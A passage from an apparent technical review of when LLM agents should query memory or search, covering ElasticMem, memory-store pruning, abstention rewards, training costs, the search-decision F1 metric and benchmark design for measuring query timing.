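ElasticMem controls how much the agent reads from memory. It stores each entry as a set of vectors, which the model processes like tokens. On ALFWorld, it retrieves ten entries once per task, and a small network allots each entry between 0 and 20 vectors, where 0 adds nothing to the context.

Feng and colleagues trained the network and the acting model together with GRPO. On ALFWorld, the reward was 1 if the agent's action matched an expert's and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for using more vectors. The table shows how a Qwen2.5-7B agent's success on 274 tasks changed with the amount of memory.

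| Entries retrieved | Most vectors per entry | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 48.9% |
| 10 | 20 | 52.9% |
| 20 | 20 | 50.4% |
| 10 | 40 | 48.2% |
| 10 | 40 in training, cut to 20 in testing | 51.1% |

Success fell with fewer entries, and also with more entries or more vectors. Cutting the larger allocations back to 20 without retraining recovered more than half of the loss, which suggests that the network had learned to let in too much. The differences are 5 to 13 tasks, so chance may explain some of them. Success was also low overall, probably in part because ElasticMem trains its agent to copy single actions rather than to complete tasks. Other teams report 76 to 82% for the same model trained with GRPO and no memory.

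### What happens as the store grows

A larger memory store needn't add much computation to each query. If the agent always retrieves five entries, the replies stay about the same length, and comparing the query with 200 entries instead of 50 takes little extra time. The greater risk is that more of the retrieved entries will be useless.

Reddy compared a memory store that kept every entry with stores limited to 50 entries. When a limited store was full, one version deleted the oldest entry. Another, called TraceRetain-CEM, deleted the entry with the lowest score, based on features such as success, age, how often the agent had used it and how much it duplicated others. The agent's weights stayed fixed.

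| Store | Clean, tasks solved of 200 | Noisy, tasks solved of 100 | Relevant entries retrieved, clean | Relevant entries retrieved, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 182 | 88 | – | – |
| Everything kept | 192 | 95 | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Oldest deleted | 190 | 94 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Lowest score deleted | 192 | 97 | 16.9% | 16.6% |

With ordinary entries, deleting three-quarters of the store meant the agent solved at most two fewer tasks out of 200. In the noisy test, Reddy added three made-up failures for every real entry, each with that entry's task description. Similarity search ranked these failures highly, so the full store returned fewer relevant entries. Deleting the oldest entries made this worse, because the remaining 50 were still mostly made-up failures.

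The differences in success between the stores are too small to rank them. Reddy also points out that the noise favoured a score that penalises failures, and that ALFWorld doesn't naturally produce so much noise. The share of relevant entries is only a rough guide to success. On the 50 new tasks, the full store returned the highest share of relevant entries, but the agent solved 47 tasks with it and 48 or 49 with the other stores.

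Pruning can still change whether the agent should query. In the earlier apple example, querying was worthwhile only if memory was relevant at least 35% of the time. A query loses 0.02 if a cluttered store is relevant 30% of the time, but gains 0.06 if pruning raises that to 50%. An agent that learned to avoid the cluttered store may therefore need further training to use the pruned one. Pruning can also delete the only entry about a rare task, which makes querying on that task worthless even if the average query improves.

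### When neither the weights nor the memory holds the answer

AnySearch acknowledges that no search budget helps if the answer is in neither the model nor the collection it searches. An outcome reward gives a wrong answer the same score as admitting ignorance, so the agent loses nothing by guessing.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, reward refusal according to how hard the question is for the model. Before this training, they estimate the probability $p$ that an agent trained without a refusal reward answers each question correctly, and count anything below 0.05 as 0.05. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal

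$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Answering earns $p$ on average. With $\gamma = 1$, refusing therefore pays more when $p$ is below 50%, and with $\gamma = 0.2$ only when it is below about 25%. The system also lowers the reward for refusing when the agent refuses more often than these estimates predict, and raises it when the agent refuses less often.

The experiments used a Qwen2.5-7B agent that could search Wikipedia, and tested it on three sets of questions that each take several facts to answer. All the versions in the table had a cold start.

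| Reward for refusing | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Adaptive, $\gamma = 0.125$ | 54.5% | 12.5% | 33.0% |
| Adaptive, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive, $\gamma = 1$ | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

With $\gamma = 0.2$, the agent gave 15.7 fewer wrong answers and 2.3 fewer right ones per hundred questions. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does at least 15% as much harm as a right answer does good. The fixed reward removed about as many wrong answers but also removed 6.4 right ones. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 1 removed another 12.0 wrong answers and another 7.1 right ones, which is a worse tradeoff.

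The cold start mattered here too. Without it, a fixed reward of only 0.05 led the agent to refuse 99.9% of questions, because refusing is easier to learn than searching. The adaptive reward avoided this collapse, and with $\gamma = 0.2$ it reduced wrong answers from 49.0% to 29.5% and correct answers from 49.3% to 45.9%. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data was less reliable. When they made up 30% of the data, the agent refused 1.8% of test questions after a cold start and 52.2% without one.

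These results come from question answering, where the agent has no source of information beyond its own knowledge and its memory. An agent looking for an apple in a kitchen can still open the cupboards if its memory contains nothing about the apple. Refusing would make sense when a task is impossible, or before an irreversible step such as a purchase when neither the agent nor its memory has the information to choose well.

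### The cost of training

Rewards for individual steps usually require extra text or extra attempts during training. The reliability reward from Sun and colleagues needs 1.6 million sample conclusions for each base model before training begins, then more at every scored step. It reuses passages the agent has already fetched, so it adds no searches.

During training, AutoSearch needs a provisional answer after each search. With 512 rollouts in each of 1,005 training steps and an average of two searches per rollout, it would generate about a million extra answers. Once trained, the 7B agent makes roughly one fewer search per question than Search-R1. If a provisional answer costs about as much as a search, the saved searches would offset the added training cost only after about a million questions.

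ProactAgent has to replay the rest of an episode for each query it scores, which takes longer as episodes grow. Zhang and colleagues' refusal reward requires a preliminary run over the training questions. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Search to Decision* that other methods of step-level credit have similar requirements, such as a teacher model or a reference model that evaluates each step using the correct answer.

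AnySearch adds little training time because its reward compares rollouts that GRPO has already generated. Training took 328 GPU-hours, compared with 320 for Search-R1. Its developers also say that other methods would need a separate agent for each budget. This overstates the saving, because their own tests ran each rival agent at several budgets, though with lower accuracy.

Building the store also takes time. Writing and encoding ElasticMem's 2,832 ALFWorld entries one after another would take about 112 minutes, which adds almost seven seconds per episode when spread over 1,000 episodes.

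### Tokens, seconds and query counts

| Method | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ElasticMem, 7B, ALFWorld | 32% fewer tokens, 36 to 39% less time | MemGen |
| AnySearch, 8B, three question sets | 7 to 15% fewer tokens | Search-R1 |
| AutoSearch, 7B, six question sets | 46% fewer searches | Search-R1 |
| Reliability reward, 7B, seven question sets | 6.8% fewer searches | HiPRAG |
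| Selective retention, ALFWorld | 37 to 55% fewer steps | No memory |

ProactAgent uses fewer rounds and tokens, though its token count is probably incomplete. AutoSearch also plots search time and response length, both of which fell during training.

Using fewer tokens doesn't always mean taking less time. In question answering, ElasticMem used more tokens than MemGen (443 per question compared with 291) but took less time on all four question sets. On ALFWorld it used fewer tokens and took less time, but part of that saving may come from finishing episodes in fewer steps.

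AnySearch's token count includes each retrieved passage only once, however many times the model reads it. Reduced retrieval also accounts for less of the token saving over Search-R1 than the totals suggest. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, AnySearch retrieved slightly more text than Search-R1 (784 tokens compared with 732) and saved tokens only because it wrote less (431 compared with 688). On PopQA, 60 of the 67 tokens saved came from shorter writing. Bamboogle was the only dataset where most of the saving came from retrieving less.

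## Measuring the decision on long-horizon benchmarks

A test of an agent with memory can measure whether the agent completed the task, how much effort it took (in steps, tokens or queries), whether each decision to query or not was correct, and whether the replies changed what the agent did. Most papers report success and effort, but neither directly shows whether the agent queried at the right moments.

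The four measures can give different results for the same episode. Suppose an agent queries its memory at step 4 and reads that apples in these kitchens are often in the bin. It keeps opening cupboards anyway, finds the apple in the tenth and completes the task. The episode was a success, the effort was high, the query was a good decision, and the reply changed nothing. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes four gates between stored experience and a better result: preservation, access, utilization and effect. In this episode, the note about apples passes preservation and access but fails at utilization.

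### Search-decision F1

Lin and colleagues, who built AdaSearch, score the agent's decision whether to search. For each question, they check an answer given without searching. If the agent didn't search, this is its original answer. Otherwise, they prompt the same model to answer again using only its own knowledge. They label the question "search not needed" if the answer is right and "search needed" if it is wrong.

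| Label | Agent didn't search | Agent searched |
|---|---|---|
| Search not needed | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Search needed | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Precision is the share of unsearched questions that the agent got right, and recall is the share of questions it could answer alone that it left unsearched. The search-decision F1 score combines them:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

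The 7B Search-R1 model searched on every question, so it had no true positives and scored 0, regardless of its accuracy. It answered 39.4% of questions correctly, compared with 27.6% for a model trained without search.

The model without search never searches, so its entries are 27.6 true positives, 72.4 false positives and no false negatives. The formula gives

$$\frac{2 \times 27.6}{2 \times 27.6 + 72.4 + 0} = 43.3\%$$

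but the paper reports 27.6%, which is the model's precision.

Averaging can't explain the difference, even though Lin and colleagues average the scores of seven question sets and an average of F1 scores can differ from the F1 score of the averages. A model that never searches and gets a share $a$ of a set right has an F1 score of $2a/(1+a)$ on that set, which is larger than $a$ unless $a$ is 0 or 1. Its average F1 score would therefore equal its average accuracy only if it got every set entirely right or entirely wrong. The results for the 3B models also rule out averaging, because they are listed separately for each set and every model that never searches still has an F1 score equal to its accuracy. On Natural Questions, for instance, Qwen2.5-3B trained without search has 21.7% for both, when its F1 score should be 35.7%.

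The published scores of agents that sometimes search do fit the formula. AdaSearch's average precision and recall with Qwen2.5-3B, 45.1% and 68.8%, give an F1 score of 54.5, close to the reported 54.0. The error therefore lowers the scores of only the models that never search. Recalculating F1 for each set raises their averages from 23.1 to 36.2 for Qwen and from 29.6 to 44.0 for Llama. This reduces AdaSearch's lead over these models from about 31 points to 18 for Qwen and 17 for Llama.

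A model that searches at random is a better baseline. If it can answer a share $k$ of questions alone and leaves a share $p$ unsearched, its expected counts give an F1 score of $2pk/(p+k)$. AdaSearch's first training stage left Qwen about as good at answering alone as the model trained without search, so $k$ is about 0.23. AdaSearch's precision and recall then imply that it left about 35% of questions unsearched. Random choices at that rate would score 28, so AdaSearch's 54 is good evidence that it learned something about which questions need a search.

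The same formula shows that F1 is biased towards searching less when an agent cannot tell what it knows. With $k$ at 0.276, an agent that searches on a random half of the questions scores 35.6, and one that never searches scores 43.3. This happens because F1 leaves out true negatives, which here are the questions on which the agent needed to search and did. Lin and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right decisions on questions that need a search and the share on questions that don't. Always searching and never searching both score 50% on this measure.

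### Why an interactive task is harder to label

A single question needs one label for whether to query memory, but a 30-step episode may need one for each step. Labeling a step means comparing how often the agent succeeds from there with a query and without one. If the true success rates are 60% and 50%, separating them by two standard errors takes about 200 continuations of each kind. That comes to 12,000 continuations per episode, and about 1.6 million for ALFWorld's 134 tasks in new rooms.

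Even with unlimited compute, the label for one step depends on what the agent does later. Suppose an agent makes two queries and both return the same fact, that the apple is in the bin. Blocking either query alone changes nothing, so a test that blocks one query at a time would label both needless, even though the agent fails when both are blocked. When a task needs two different facts, one from each query, blocking either query causes a failure, so each gets credit for the whole success.

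Estimating the average benefit of querying takes far fewer runs than labeling individual queries. A tester could replay 400 of a trained agent's queries once each, with the query blocked, and average the difference in success. In the example above, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point benefit but not to identify which queries were needless. To look for missed queries, the tester would insert queries at random steps where the agent acted without one.

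Cai and colleagues already have a procedure for this in ProactAgent, but they use the replays for training and present only three as case studies. The procedure leaves out the first and last queries only when a rollout has at least three queries, so it can test even an episode with a single query.

### Tasks built around a known need

In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) avoid replays by deciding in advance whether each task they build will need tools. They call a tool external if it does something a language model cannot do by itself, such as changing a record, fetching live or private data, or processing images. Their benchmark has 310 tasks that depend entirely on external tools, 398 that a model should be able to do alone, such as translation, and 368 hybrids of the two.

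Each model takes two tests. In the *knowing* test it lists the tools a task requires without running any, and in the *acting* test it tries to solve the task with the tools available. If $T$ is the set of required tools and $X$ is the set that the model lists or uses, the score is

$$J(X, T) = \frac{|X \cap T|}{|X \cup T|}$$

or 1 if both sets are empty. An internal task requires no tools, so the model scores 1 if it calls none and 0 if it calls any. The acting score on internal tasks is therefore the share of them on which the model left the tools alone. The combined score is the harmonic mean of knowing and acting, averaged over the three regions.

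| Model | External, acting | Hybrid, acting | Internal, knowing | Internal, acting | Internal tasks solved | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5 | 36.6 | 94.2 | 58.5 | 60.8% | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.9 | 50.1 | 68.1 | 32.7 | 86.7% | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.2 | 57.3 | 36.7 | 41.3 | 58.8% | 62.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 96.2 | 55.8 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 96.2% | 55.7 |
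| Qwen3-Max | 95.9 | 55.4 | 13.3 | 18.6 | 96.0% | 52.0 |

GPT-5 correctly judged that it needed no tool on 94% of the internal tasks, but called one on 41% of them anyway. Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap in their calculator experiments, where models often failed to act on a need that was detectable in their activations. Qwen3-Max instead misjudged the need itself, answering that it needed a tool on 87% of the same tasks.

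Li and colleagues conclude that awareness of one's own abilities correlates with success. This holds on the external tasks, but the correlation is reversed on the internal ones. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, used no tools on 41 to 59% of internal tasks and solved only 59 to 61% of them. Ten others solved 83 to 96%, and nine of those ten went without tools on at most a third. If the models could do these tasks unaided, calling a tool should make little difference. Some models may not have been able to, because the labels are based on the type of tool and are the same for every model. The judge, GPT-4.1, may also have favoured answers based on a tool's output.

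The benchmark barely measures timing. Its score compares sets of tools, so a model that calls the right tool ten times, or at the wrong step, scores as well as one that calls it once, when needed.

### Correct agents searched less

An agent doing web research usually clearly needs to search, but it still has to decide when to stop. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 830 difficult questions with the same retriever and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked which documents contain evidence and which are enough to give the answer, so the researchers could check what each search found.

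The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. When agents disagreed on the same question, the correct ones made 14 fewer searches on average and found a share of the answer-bearing documents that was 54 percentage points higher. Because this comparison is between agents on the same question, the difference in searches can't be explained by hard questions needing more of them.

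A link between fewer searches and success does not show that searching less makes an agent more accurate. For example, an agent might have a 10% chance of finding the answer with each search and stop once it finds it or after 30 searches. Its successful attempts would average 8.7 searches and its failures would always take 30, even though every search had the same chance of success. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent may search for longer because it is failing.

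Their records of what each search found show that 77 to 94% of searches added no new evidence. On the 366 questions where some agents found a document that gives the answer and others did not, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others only 2.2%. So the models could rarely have answered from their own knowledge, and a rule that discouraged searching at the start would have been harmful. After finding such a document, the agents kept searching, and 58 to 74% of their later searches added nothing.

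The documents also make it possible to distinguish two kinds of failure. In a *retrieval gap*, the agent never finds a document that gives the answer, while in a *utilization gap*, it finds one and still answers wrongly. Retrieval gaps made up 52 to 64% of errors for five agents. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, utilization gaps made up 52%. Deepseek V4 Pro's accuracy was within a point of Kimi K2.6's, but most of its errors were retrieval gaps, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown.

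These labels are based on a search's result. A search that had a good chance of finding something was a sensible decision even if it found nothing, and counting it as wasted penalizes the agent for bad luck. An experience store also has no such marks to check against.

### What success and effort can show

Success rates on ALFWorld are the least informative about query timing, because an agent can do very well there without memory. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on successful episodes from a scripted expert. Without memory, the model completed 94.1% of the tasks in new rooms, compared with 89.6% for the expert. Such an agent could query at random, or never, and still score well.

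The test is also small, with only 134 tasks. At a success rate of 85%, the difference between two equally good agents has a standard error of 4.4 points. For a three-point gain from better timing to reach two standard errors, the test would need more than 1,100 tasks. Running both agents on the same tasks helps somewhat, because the tester can then set aside the tasks where both succeed or both fail.

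ScienceWorld leaves more room for memory to help, and ProactAgent's largest gain came there. A higher score may still come from something other than better decisions about when to query, such as better stored entries, better use of the replies, more skill at the experiments or, in ProactAgent's case, the entries it always retrieves at the start.

WebShop's product pages show most of what the agent needs. MemHarness lost only two points there without its memory, so the success rate on WebShop is a weak measure of whether an agent queries at the right time. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the agent trained with GRPO alone averaged 79.3 out of 100 for how well its purchases matched the instructions, but fully succeeded on only 66.1% of tasks. Memory might therefore improve many purchases without changing the success rate.

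In principle, StuLife is the best suited of the four benchmarks, because its later tasks depend on what the agent learned earlier. But ProactAgent failed about 88% of StuLife's tasks, and a well-timed query gets no credit if the agent then fails for another reason. On ALFWorld, the agent succeeds so often that its success rate doesn't reveal needless queries.

Measuring effort by average rounds has a similar weakness, because the average usually includes failures, which tend to last longest. On ScienceWorld, ProactAgent had a success rate of 73.5%, compared with 55.5% for GRPO with Reflexion. Suppose every success takes 15 rounds and every failure 40. That difference in success rate alone would lower the average from 26.1 rounds to 21.6, with no successful episode becoming shorter. The actual average fell from 27.5 to 18.4, so under these assumptions about half of the drop would come from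 having fewer failures. Reporting rounds separately for successes would remove this effect.

### Comparing scores across papers

Papers often set their results beside scores from other papers, and on ALFWorld this can mislead badly. All three results below use Qwen2.5-7B.

| Study | Method | Success | Same model, untrained, without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | GRPO without memory | 67.69% | 27.69% |
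| Wu and colleagues | GRPO without memory | 76.4% | 14.5% |
| Ferraz and colleagues | No training, expert episodes in memory | 83.6% | 29.9% |

The success rates in the table can't be safely compared across studies, because the tests must differ. The last column shows the same untrained model scoring twice as high in one study as in another. Retrieval without any training has higher success rates than reinforcement learning, but it may not be the better method.

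The three evaluations differ in their tasks and in how they average scores. Ferraz and colleagues use ALFWorld's 134 tasks in new rooms. Cai and colleagues say they use the official test set, but their percentages are consistent with 195 tasks, which matches neither of ALFWorld's standard sets. Wu and colleagues average over the six task types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. Their GRPO score would rise from 76.4% to about 78.1% if each type were weighted by its number of tasks in the 140-task set, which is consistent with other MemHarness results. The averaging therefore doesn't explain why their score is higher than Cai and colleagues'.

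The agents also work under different conditions. MemHarness and its trained baselines have up to 50 steps and see only the last three exchanges with the environment. One of the methods tested alongside ProactAgent averaged 38.6 rounds, so the limit there was at least 39. Ferraz and colleagues write the limit as $T$ in their main text and give the agent the whole episode so far. Their prompt lists the general forms of action, such as "go to" followed by a place. Some other studies make the task easier by listing the exact actions available at each step. The two GRPO agents were also trained differently: Cai and colleagues began with a supervised cold start, while Wu and colleagues list theirs as reinforcement learning only.

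The memories differ even more. Ferraz and colleagues fill theirs with whole episodes by the scripted expert, some of them on the same types of task as the test. Their model's weights don't change, but it can copy the expert's demonstrations, whereas ProactAgent and MemHarness learn from their own attempts. Ferraz and colleagues' 83.6% also comes from their best retrieval settings. With two episodes retrieved once at the start, the same model's results work out to about 77%.

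So the three scores don't show whether reinforcement learning works better than retrieval. Comparisons within each study are more reliable. In Ferraz and colleagues' study, relevant demonstrations raised an untrained model's score from 29.9% to 83.6%, but the agent didn't decide when to retrieve them.

They also trained agents on the easier types of task and tested them on harder types that the agents had never practised, a change to the benchmark that other studies could copy. On ALFWorld's hard tasks, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 90.2% after fine-tuning with retrieved episodes in its context, with retrieval also available in the test. The effects of timing should be much easier to detect on a benchmark where memory can add almost 70 points than on one where it adds two.

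### A fair test of timing

To measure timing, a tester would keep the tasks, the step limit and the store's contents the same, and change only the steps at which the agent queries the store or the results it gets back.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Learned querying and random querying at the same rate | Timing |
| Random querying and no querying | Memory at arbitrary moments |
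| Learned querying and querying at every step | Whether selecting moments beats constant access |
| Real replies and empty replies | The content of the replies |
| Real replies and replies meant for other tasks | How far the agent depends on relevant advice |

If an agent completes 60% of tasks without querying memory, 68% with queries at random moments, and 71% with learned timing, then random querying adds eight percentage points and learned timing adds three more. If a study reported only the 60% and the 71%, readers could credit the timing with all 11 points.

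Matching a random rule to the agent's query rate isn't enough to isolate the agent's judgement if it queries mostly near the start, because early replies have longer to help. A tester could instead take the steps at which the agent queried in one task and force queries at the same steps in another. This keeps the number of queries and their usual positions, but the timing no longer depends on what the agent has just seen. The agent may write poor requests at moments it wouldn't have chosen, so a version trained with random timing would be a fairer baseline.

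An agent that learned to rely on memory can perform worse with memory switched off than an agent trained without it, as seems to have happened with SkillRL in the EDGE experiments. A tester should therefore include both kinds of agent when measuring performance without queries.

An agent that receives empty replies still pauses to write a request, unlike one that never queries. If it does as well with empty replies as with real ones, the pause may be helping more than the memory. Replies meant for other tasks can also be used for the fourth measurement, whether a reply changes behaviour. The tester can return the agent to a saved step, swap the reply and count how often the next action changes.

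These comparisons need enough tasks to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose that, on a benchmark of 134 tasks, learned querying succeeds on ten tasks where random querying fails, and random querying succeeds on four where learned querying fails. Learned querying leads by 4.5 percentage points, but two equally good rules would produce a split at least this uneven 18% of the time. Ferraz and colleagues use a paired test of this kind for their main comparisons.

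Published studies have run parts of this design.

| Study | No querying | Fixed schedule | Learned timing | Empty or wrong memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Separately trained agent | Retrieval not chosen by the agent | Yes | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Same agent with memory off, and an agent trained without it | No | Yes | False descriptions of where advice came from |
| Ferraz and colleagues | Yes | Once at the start, and every step | No | Both |

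Ferraz and colleagues' comparison of retrieval schedules shows that an average success rate can hide the effects of when an agent retrieves. With four episodes in the context, Ministral 3-8B completed 64.2% of ALFWorld tasks when it retrieved once and 63.8% when it retrieved at every step, compared with 4.5% without memory. But retrieving at every step raised success on the easy tasks from 63.5% to 70.6% and lowered it on the hard ones from 65.0% to 55.7%. Each new retrieval replaced the earlier episodes, so on hard tasks the agent may have lost the example it was following.

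They also gave this model a store containing only episodes from the wrong types of task. With two episodes retrieved at the start, it completed 11.5% of the hard ALFWorld tasks, compared with 47.0% when the store held episodes of the right types and 0% without memory. The model apparently learned something even from badly matched episodes, perhaps the form of the commands.

None of the three studies compared learned querying with random querying at the same rate. In the closest comparison, MemGen's learned trigger beat random triggering at the best of three rates by 1.4 to 3.6 points, but on tasks where the model takes no actions in an environment. The closest comparison on interactive tasks used τ²-Bench, where a second model that chose when to give reminders did no better than one that gave them at every step.
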